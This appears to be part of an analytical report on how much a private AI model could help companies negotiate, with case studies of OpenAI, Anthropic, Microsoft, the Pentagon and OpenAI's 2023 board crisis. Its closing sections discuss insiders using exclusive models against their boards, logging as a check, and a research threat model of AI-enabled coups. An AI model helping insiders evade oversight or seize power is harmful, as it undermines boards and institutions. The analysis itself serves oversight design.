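### What better human advisers earn

Companies already pay for expert help in large deals, and finance researchers have tested whether the most prestigious investment banks get better results than the rest. This is a useful comparison for a private model because both groups of clients have an adviser and differ in the adviser's quality.

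Golubov, Petmezas and Travlos, in *When It Pays to Pay Your Investment Banker* (2012), found that top-tier banks earned higher returns for buyers in acquisitions, but only when the target was publicly traded. These higher returns were worth $65.83m to the average buyer's shareholders. The top-tier banks found mergers with larger total gains and won the buyer a larger share of them. The researchers suggest that the effect is limited to listed targets because those deals demand more skill and put more of the bank's reputation at risk.

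In a later study, *The role of investment bankers*, Guo et al. (2018) analysed 3,420 American deals from 1990 to 2012 and found instead that top-tier banks helped only buyers that were short of finance. These buyers did 1.45 percent better over five days and 24.27 percent better over three years. They also paid the lowest premiums and completed the smallest proportion of their deals, as one would expect if their banks were more willing to walk away.

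The three-year figure is too large to credit to advice on a single deal. Elite banks can choose their clients, and they may pick companies that would have done well anyway. Guo et al. controlled for the characteristics of the firm, the deal and the market, but these controls can miss strengths that the bankers noticed when choosing clients.

Neither study found that a better bank helps every client, so a private model may not help in every deal either. The $65.83m is close to what an advised executive might gain in the $30bn round, but it includes the benefit of choosing a better target, and it comes from takeovers, not funding rounds. Lee writes in *Do boutique investment banks have the Midas touch* that researchers have since turned from banks' reputations to their knowledge of particular industries. A private model would not automatically have an advantage in that knowledge.

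### OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's renegotiation with Microsoft in 2025 is one of the best-documented deals between an AI company and an investor. Microsoft had put more than $13bn into OpenAI since 2019. OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to turn its business into a more conventional for-profit company, which would let it raise more money and eventually list its shares. OpenAI (2025) listed the main terms in a statement published on 28 October.

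| What Microsoft got | What OpenAI got |
|---|---|
| About 27 percent of the restructured company, worth about $135bn | Microsoft's support for the restructuring |
| Rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even after AGI | Consumer hardware left out of those rights |
| An independent panel to check any declaration of AGI | Freedom to develop some products with other companies |
| A promise to buy another $250bn of Microsoft's cloud services | An end to Microsoft's right of first refusal on its computing |
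| Freedom to pursue AGI alone or with others | Freedom to release some open-weight models |

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means a system that can do most economically valuable mental work at least as well as a person. Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Until this agreement, OpenAI alone could decide that, and Microsoft worried that OpenAI would declare it too early, according to Fortune (2025).

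Both sides had other leverage. Microsoft could leave the talks and keep its existing contract, which gave it access to OpenAI's technology until 2030, Techzine reported, citing the Financial Times. OpenAI was in more of a hurry. A $40bn funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank could shrink by $10bn if OpenAI failed to restructure by the end of 2025, according to NBC Philadelphia's *OpenAI funding round could be cut by $10 billion*. OpenAI also considered accusing Microsoft of anti-competitive practices, Verdict reported, citing The Wall Street Journal.

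The size of Microsoft's stake is not enough to show how much OpenAI gained from the negotiation. The two companies had discussed a stake of anywhere from 20 to 49 percent, according to Pakistan Today's *Microsoft considers ending talks with OpenAI over equity disagreement*. At the final valuation, each percentage point was worth $5bn, so the range covered $145bn, and a final stake of 27 percent would mean OpenAI won about three quarters of that. This estimate treats the ends of the range as the companies' reservation values, but numbers that come up in talks are not reservation values. It also leaves out what else OpenAI conceded, such as the promise to buy cloud services and the longer rights to its models. By August the talks had stalled over access to OpenAI's software, intellectual property and the AGI clause, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's restructuring stalls*, so OpenAI may have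 secured the lower stake by conceding on other terms.

The parties' positions can explain most of these terms. The panel looks more like the work of a skilled negotiator, because it settled a question neither side would have trusted the other to answer. But appointing independent experts is a familiar way to settle such disputes, and an experienced lawyer or a public model could have suggested it.

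Six months later the two companies changed the deal again. Under the amendment that OpenAI (2026) announced in April, Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive and OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud company. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a cap, regardless of what OpenAI's technology achieved.

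OpenAI's alternatives had improved in the meantime. Amazon had announced plans to invest $50bn in OpenAI, which planned to use large amounts of Amazon's chips, according to the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft (2026). Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the arrangement but took no legal action. The change is what bargaining theory would predict when one side finds another partner, though the timing doesn't prove that Amazon's offer caused it.

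### Anthropic's computing contracts

Computing contracts involve far more money than most funding rounds. By November 2026 Anthropic had signed about $895.4bn of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It also disclosed there an operating loss of $567m for the third quarter.

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed the loss primarily on two costs. One was $5.0bn of computing under short-term contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than comparable computing under its multi-year contracts. The other was a $2.0bn non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, which was unrelated to suppliers.

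If "significantly more" means 25 percent, the same computing would have cost $4bn under long contracts, and Anthropic paid an extra $1bn in one quarter because it bought late. Suppose Anthropic would have paid up to 10 percent more than it did, and its suppliers would have accepted as little as 10 percent less. The surplus to bargain over would be $1bn, and a private delegate that won 5 more percentage points of that surplus would have saved $50m. On these invented but reasonable numbers, ordering early would have saved twenty times as much as bargaining better.

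Paying more for short contracts is not necessarily a mistake, because they partly insure Anthropic against being locked into a long contract if demand falls. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its own commitments to suppliers remain. A model that forecast demand well could help Anthropic decide how much of that insurance to buy, which might be worth more than anything the model did during the talks.

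The contracts with Elon Musk's SpaceX show how both sides' needs affect the terms. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25bn a month for computing through May 2029, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the computing back, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. He added that SpaceX might renew the deal at a higher or lower price, or might not renew it.

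By October the payments had grown to about $3.1bn a month at full delivery. Neither side could give notice before January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). Anthropic had gained some security while buying about two and a half times as much. SpaceX had also come to need the money, as one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5 percent of its third-quarter revenue (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*). That dependence may explain the change in terms better than anyone's negotiating skill.

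Anthropic is also improving its alternatives. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had $146.6bn of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, which lets it wait, and that it plans to replace costly short-term computing with its own dedicated infrastructure.

Some suppliers are also lenders and shareholders, so their deals have many terms to trade. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), the chipmaker Broadcom will accept up to $42bn of Anthropic's notes, at 9 percent interest, instead of cash for chip rent. If all of those notes were outstanding, a rate one percentage point lower would save $420m a year. Google can tie $30bn of its funding to revenue targets. Like the approval bonus in the licensing exercise, this can help both sides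 if Anthropic is more confident than Google that it will meet the targets.

Outsiders can't work out who gained more from these deals, because Anthropic blacked out the chip prices, the revenue targets and several of the prices at which funding converts into shares. There is also no public evidence about whether OpenAI or Anthropic used an unreleased model to bargain in any of them. The deals show that bargaining position mattered a great deal, but they don't rule out that a private model also helped.

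### Counterparties with strong models of their own

If the surplus in Anthropic's computing contracts averages 10 percent of their value, each percentage point of that surplus is worth about $0.9bn over the contracts' life. An AI adviser that won 2 or 3 extra points on every contract would save Anthropic around $2bn, many times what it could gain in the $30bn funding round. But Anthropic would need a better adviser than any supplier has, and several of the largest suppliers build advanced models themselves.

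Google's cloud contract accounts for about $121.3bn of Anthropic's commitments, and Google has its own unreleased models. SpaceX also had an unreleased model, Grok 5, which the filing Willison quotes describes as still in training. An insider at Anthropic could have a model one release ahead of the public's and still be level with Google or behind it.

Microsoft's position with OpenAI was stronger still. Its research rights under the 2025 agreement covered "models intended for internal deployment or research only", until the panel confirmed AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Those rights didn't guarantee that Microsoft's negotiators could use such a model in time for a meeting. If they could, OpenAI would have almost no private lead over them, and they could also rehearse against the model advising OpenAI. The April 2026 announcement mentions Microsoft's licence to models and products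 but not its research rights.

An insider can't estimate its gain by multiplying the best measured advantage by the value of the largest contract, because the counterparties with the most money at stake are often the best equipped to negotiate. The insider is more likely to have its full advantage against a pension fund, but those deals are usually smaller.

### Checking the facts and meeting again

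Before paying $30bn, an investor will normally carry out due diligence, in which its lawyers, accountants and engineers examine the company's records. Doing this for $50m would cost less than 0.2 percent of the investment and remove most of what the company could gain by exaggerating.

The company can also use its model to look for risks on the other side of a deal. About $213.8bn of Anthropic's commitments depend on conditions, such as the supplier finding finance or a site, or include a right to terminate, according to Cape Fear Advisors. One contract with the cloud company Lambda includes $34.9bn that lapses if Lambda fails to secure its facility lease. Suppose the chance of that is 10 percent, and that replacing the computing at short notice would cost 25 percent more. The expected extra cost is then about $0.9bn. If Anthropic used its model to find the risk early and lined up a second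 supplier, it could save more than by haggling over the rate.

Finally, most of these companies will negotiate again. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10bn of revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*), so neither can easily ignore the relationship when they negotiate. Frequent renegotiation also shortens the time a clever term stays in force. OpenAI and Microsoft argued for months over what would happen to their payments after AGI, and six months after settling the question they made the payments independent of AGI.

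Hard bargaining can also cost the company money later. Suppose it uses a private delegate to press for 55 percent of the surplus in the $30bn round and gains $170m. The investor resents this and holds out for 2 more points of the surplus in each of the next three rounds. If those rounds are the same size, the company loses about $205m, which is more than it gained. This could happen even if the investor never learned that a model was involved, as long as it felt the company had pushed too hard.

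## Working out the gain with governments and the company's own board

An AI company that dislikes an investor's terms can look for another investor, but it can't replace the government of the country it works in. A government can pass laws, refuse to buy from the company, investigate it or force it to act. It can use any of these powers to make refusing a deal worse for the company, which weakens the company's walk-away option.

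Suppose a defence contract would create a surplus of $200m, and an even split would give the company $100m. The department then threatens to blacklist the company if it refuses. A blacklisting would cost the company $1bn of other business and has a 40 percent chance of surviving in court, so walking away now costs an expected $400m. The gap between a deal and no deal grows from $200m to $600m, and an even split leaves the company with:

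−$400m + 0.5 × $600m = −$100m

The threat costs the company $200m. A private delegate that won 55 percent of the surplus would recover only $30m of that. A model that found a legal argument that cut the chance of blacklisting from 40 to 30 percent would recover $50m without taking part in the talks.

Money can't settle every dispute with a government, though. Officials don't personally keep what they win, and they answer to courts, legislators and voters. So they may refuse a clause that looks like surrender, no matter how much the company offers on other terms.

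### Where skill could pay

Drafting is probably the best opportunity, because officials often have less time and fewer technical staff than the company. Government lawyers told a court in July 2026 that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the US defence department can't evaluate them as it would hardware, according to Associated Press' *Judge* (2026). Wording can also decide who earns money for years. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* explains that negotiations over intellectual property rights determine whether the department can upgrade military AI systems without the original contractor. If upgrades will cost $40m a year for five years, and a contractor without competition can charge 20 percent more, a clause that shuts out competitors is worth $40m in total.

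Shortening a deadline can be worth more. A draft executive order in May 2026 would have given the government 90 days to review powerful models. After industry objected, President Trump signed a version that gave it 30 days, PPC Land reports. If a company waits the full period before each release, and a new model would add $10m a day to its profit, the change is worth $600m per release. But the companies may not have needed clever arguments. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to Fortune (2026), and one of the objectors was David Sacks, his former AI adviser.

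A company can also try to trade concessions across agencies, for example by offering one cheap access to a model while another writes a reporting rule. A model could track what each agency wants. However, the agency that gets the cheap access usually can't promise how the other will write its rule, and a court may strike down a rule adopted for improper reasons.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Negotiating skill is worth least when neither side will move on the main issue. In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) failed to renegotiate their July 2025 contract. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), under that contract Claude had become the first frontier model approved for classified government networks.

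In February, Anthropic's chief executive described the dispute in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic wanted to exclude two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but the department would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use". It threatened to drop Anthropic, to label it a supply chain risk, and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the safeguards. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradict each other, since one treats Claude as a danger and the other treats it as essential. The department carried out the first two threats, cancelling its contracts with Anthropic and barring other contractors from using it as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

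Both sides had good alternatives. Hours after the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal that let the military use its models for "all lawful purposes" (The Next Web, 2026). Anthropic still had its commercial customers, the vast majority of whom were unaffected, according to Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026). The financial effect of the refusal is disputed. Anthropic says it lost billions of dollars of business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), but The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes an April court order that mentions some evidence that refusing helped the company financially.

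Anthropic and the department had no zone of agreement on the two excluded uses, so a better negotiator would have had no surplus to claim. They disagreed partly about who should decide. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a company embedded in military systems can't reserve "a private veto over lawful operations". The department did not accept Anthropic's offer to help make autonomous weapons more reliable. Vaguer wording might have let both sides sign, and some OpenAI employees have called their own company's phrase deliberately ambiguous. But an ambiguous clause only postpones the argument until someone wants to use the system in the disputed way.

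A more tactful negotiator might have limited the damage to a lost contract, with no blacklisting. In August Judge Rita Lin found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the government. But quieter talks would have meant giving up whatever Anthropic gained from taking a public stand.

Since then, the courts have changed the two sides' positions more than their negotiators have. Lin struck down one designation and blocked Trump's government-wide ban, but her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, as the newsletter Popular AI explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026). In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. One judge in the majority had called the model a "fundamental black box" at the hearing, while the eventual dissenter had called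 the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

### OpenAI and two attorneys general

OpenAI's 2025 restructuring left more to negotiate. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop the change. OpenAI could have kept its old structure, but part of its funding from SoftBank depended on completing the restructuring by the end of the year.

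Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group critical of the change, counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general won.

| Issue | OpenAI's proposal, December 2024 | Terms reached, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | No more than a minority shareholder's | Appoints the company's directors and can halt a model's release |
| Safety decisions | No duty to put the mission first | Directors may consider only the mission |
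| State oversight | None of the company | Regular meetings and notice of major changes |
| Nonprofit's stake | About $30bn, or 9 to 19 percent, according to press reports | About $130bn, or 26 percent |
| Nonprofit's right to govern AGI | None | None beyond the powers above |

Much of the rise from $30bn to $130bn came from OpenAI's higher valuation. At the final valuation of $500bn, the increase in the nonprofit's percentage was worth between $35bn and $85bn. In return, the nonprofit gave up its right to all profits above a cap. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of that cap, so outsiders can't tell whether the nonprofit gained overall.

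The attorneys general had strong leverage, and they also had resources that officials usually lack. Delaware's review lasted more than a year, and the state hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The two offices worked together, which made it harder for OpenAI to play one against the other.

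Even so, some of the clauses leave OpenAI some discretion. In the memorandum it signed with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI promises to keep its headquarters in the state, subject to its boards' legal duties. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a move. Most of the company's directors must be independent, but its own board decides who qualifies. Not For Private Gain adds that the safety committee's powers are either loosely defined or set out in documents that aren't public. It also notes that two thirds of the shareholders can dismiss up to a third of the board in any twelve months.

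A company with a model that is superb at drafting would look for this kind of wording, though ordinary lawyers write such clauses all the time. Critics think OpenAI got too much. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) cites complaints in its headline that the deal is "full of holes", and one critic told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory". Not For Private Gain also has objections, but calls the result a substantial improvement on the original proposal.

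### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's name for AI) is much shorter and weaker. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It calls for four layers of checks: internal controls on frontier models, an internal team that tests those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest. It creates no new legal duties (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

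The government's alternative to a pact was regulation, which Trump did not want, and the companies' was to keep making separate promises. A run of security incidents had put both sides under pressure to act, so a light voluntary pact suited them. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

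Nobody can enforce the accord, so a better negotiator had little to gain at the signing but may have more to gain from the details that follow. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the White House said in December that the companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. That leaves only weeks to define an adequate control, so a company that arrives with a finished draft could influence the definition. The accord also leaves open turning its measures into law, so a favourable definition might last for years. However, some of the other signatories also have strong unreleased models and can prepare drafts just as quickly.

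### Bargaining with the board

A board is an unusual counterparty because it employs the executive and can dismiss them. The executive also owes the company a loyalty and candour they would not owe an outside investor. But the board depends on management for most of what it knows. An investor expects a sales pitch and checks it, while directors can't be that suspicious of every board paper. A model that helps write those papers can influence a decision by selecting and ordering true facts.

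An executive with sole access to the best model might use it to bargain over pay, voting control, the terms of their removal or a restructuring. Suppose a chief executive would stay for as little as $600m of shares, and the board would pay up to $1bn to keep her. If negotiating through the model gets her 55 percent of that $400m range instead of half, she gains $20m. In the $30bn funding round, the same share of the surplus would earn a chief executive with a 2 percent stake only $3.4m, because the other shareholders get the rest. An insider may therefore gain more by using the model to negotiate with the company than by using it on the company's behalf.

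The terms for removing a chief executive can matter more than her pay. If she sits on a board of seven, dismissing her by simple majority takes the votes of four of the six other directors. If each of them is as likely as not to vote against her, and they decide independently, the chance of dismissal is 34 percent. Requiring two thirds of the board raises the votes needed to five and cuts the chance to 11 percent. Real directors influence each other, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how much one clause can protect her. A tired board might accept the clause as a measure for stability.

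The board's main alternative to keeping the current chief executive is appointing another. If it has a credible successor ready, it will pay less to retain the current one, much as the founder's buyer pays less once it finds a second product.

### OpenAI's board crisis

In November 2023, a dispute between OpenAI's board and its chief executive ended within five days, decided by what each side could do without a deal. On 17 November, four of the board's six members dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and removed Greg Brockman as chairman. The board said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave few details. Altman owned no shares in OpenAI directly and had no legal power to reverse the decision.

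Over the next few days the board's position collapsed. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them, including Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted for the dismissal. If the board held out, it might control a company with almost no staff. The employees had money at stake, because a planned share sale at a valuation of about $86bn was in danger.

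Altman returned, but the board won some concessions. Adam D'Angelo, another of the directors who had dismissed Altman, stayed on a new three-person board with Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers. Altman and Brockman gave up their seats, and Altman accepted an outside investigation. It concluded in March 2024 that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board.

Nothing public suggests that either side used an AI model to bargain, and Altman had little need for one. The board might have gained more from better preparation. According to OpenAI's summary of the investigation, the directors acted without warning key stakeholders and did not expect to destabilise the company. A competent adviser, human or AI, would have told them to find out what Microsoft and the staff would do and to have a successor ready that both could accept.

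The crisis also shows how little a board may know. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Directors in that position might not know that the company had a powerful unreleased model, let alone that the chief executive was using it to prepare for talks with them.

### Access, records and a special committee

Once directors do know, they have authority over the model that no investor has, because the company owns it and the board directs the company's affairs under Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic. Directors can demand access to the same model, forbid executives to use unreleased models in talks about their own contracts, and dismiss anyone who breaks that rule. Equal access is therefore easier for the board to obtain than for an outside counterparty.

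Delaware law also lets a director inspect the company's books and records for a purpose related to the director's job. An executive's prompts and the model's answers would probably count if they sit on company servers. In practice, the harder problem is that someone has to log every use of the model, and an executive could still ask for advice in general terms that never mention the board. The engineers who run the logs also usually report to the chief executive, so the logs should go straight to a committee or an outside auditor. The White House Accord's board committee would be a natural recipient, but the accord deals with risks from the models themselves, so it doesn't require companies to report how executives use them.

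OpenAI's memorandum with California goes further in requiring the company to give the nonprofit access to its research, AI models and staff when the nonprofit reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. The chair of the safety committee must also receive whatever the company's directors regularly receive. But the nonprofit's right of access may not cover a dispute over pay, because it exists to support the mission, and the chair's right is of little use if management keeps the directors uninformed too. The two boards also have nearly the same members.

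When an executive has a personal interest in a deal, the board can appoint a special committee of directors who have no stake in it. The committee hires its own lawyers and bankers, meets without the executive, and should have the power to refuse the deal. In the pay example, advisers who cost $2m pay for themselves if they win back half a percentage point of the $400m range. The advisers can also use a good public model, which would leave the executive with only the private model's lead over it. Courts tend to give more weight to approval by an informed and independent committee, so the executive benefits too. The arrangement works less well if the committee gets all its forecasts from the executive's staff, or if its members owe their seats to the executive.

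### Exclusive access and insider power

Some researchers worry about much larger gains than a better pay package. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a few people could seize power, even over a state, if they had exclusive access to AI that outperforms experts in fields such as strategy, persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons development. Bargaining matters in their argument mainly as part of strategy and persuasion, for example in winning allies or weakening oversight, and they don't estimate what it would achieve alone. Their proposed safeguards include sharing strong capabilities among several independent parties and monitoring how insiders use them.

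A central point in their argument is that people who seize power have always needed others to cooperate, and AI could replace those others. OpenAI's crisis in 2023 is a useful test. The staff's threat to leave worked because the company could not run without them. If AI could have done most of their work, the threat would have been weaker, which would have helped the board. If staff opposed a chief executive who controlled the AI, their weaker threat would help the chief executive instead.

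*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, rejects much of what that paper assumes, though it is not a reply to it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that capability is different from power, because institutions can limit what even a very capable system may do. They also predict that AI will not greatly outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Another objection is that rivals may be only months behind, so no group would have exclusive access for long. Sharing an unreleased model more widely also gives thieves more places to steal it from.

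The measured results favour the sceptics for the models tested so far, since a one-release lead is worth perhaps 5 percentage points of the surplus. Davidson and colleagues consider a far larger lead, which a company might gain if its AI sped up its own research. But even an insider who could take 90 percent of the surplus would get only 90 percent of what the board was prepared to concede. To get more, the insider would have to weaken the board's ability to refuse, for example with a clause that makes the insider harder to dismiss.
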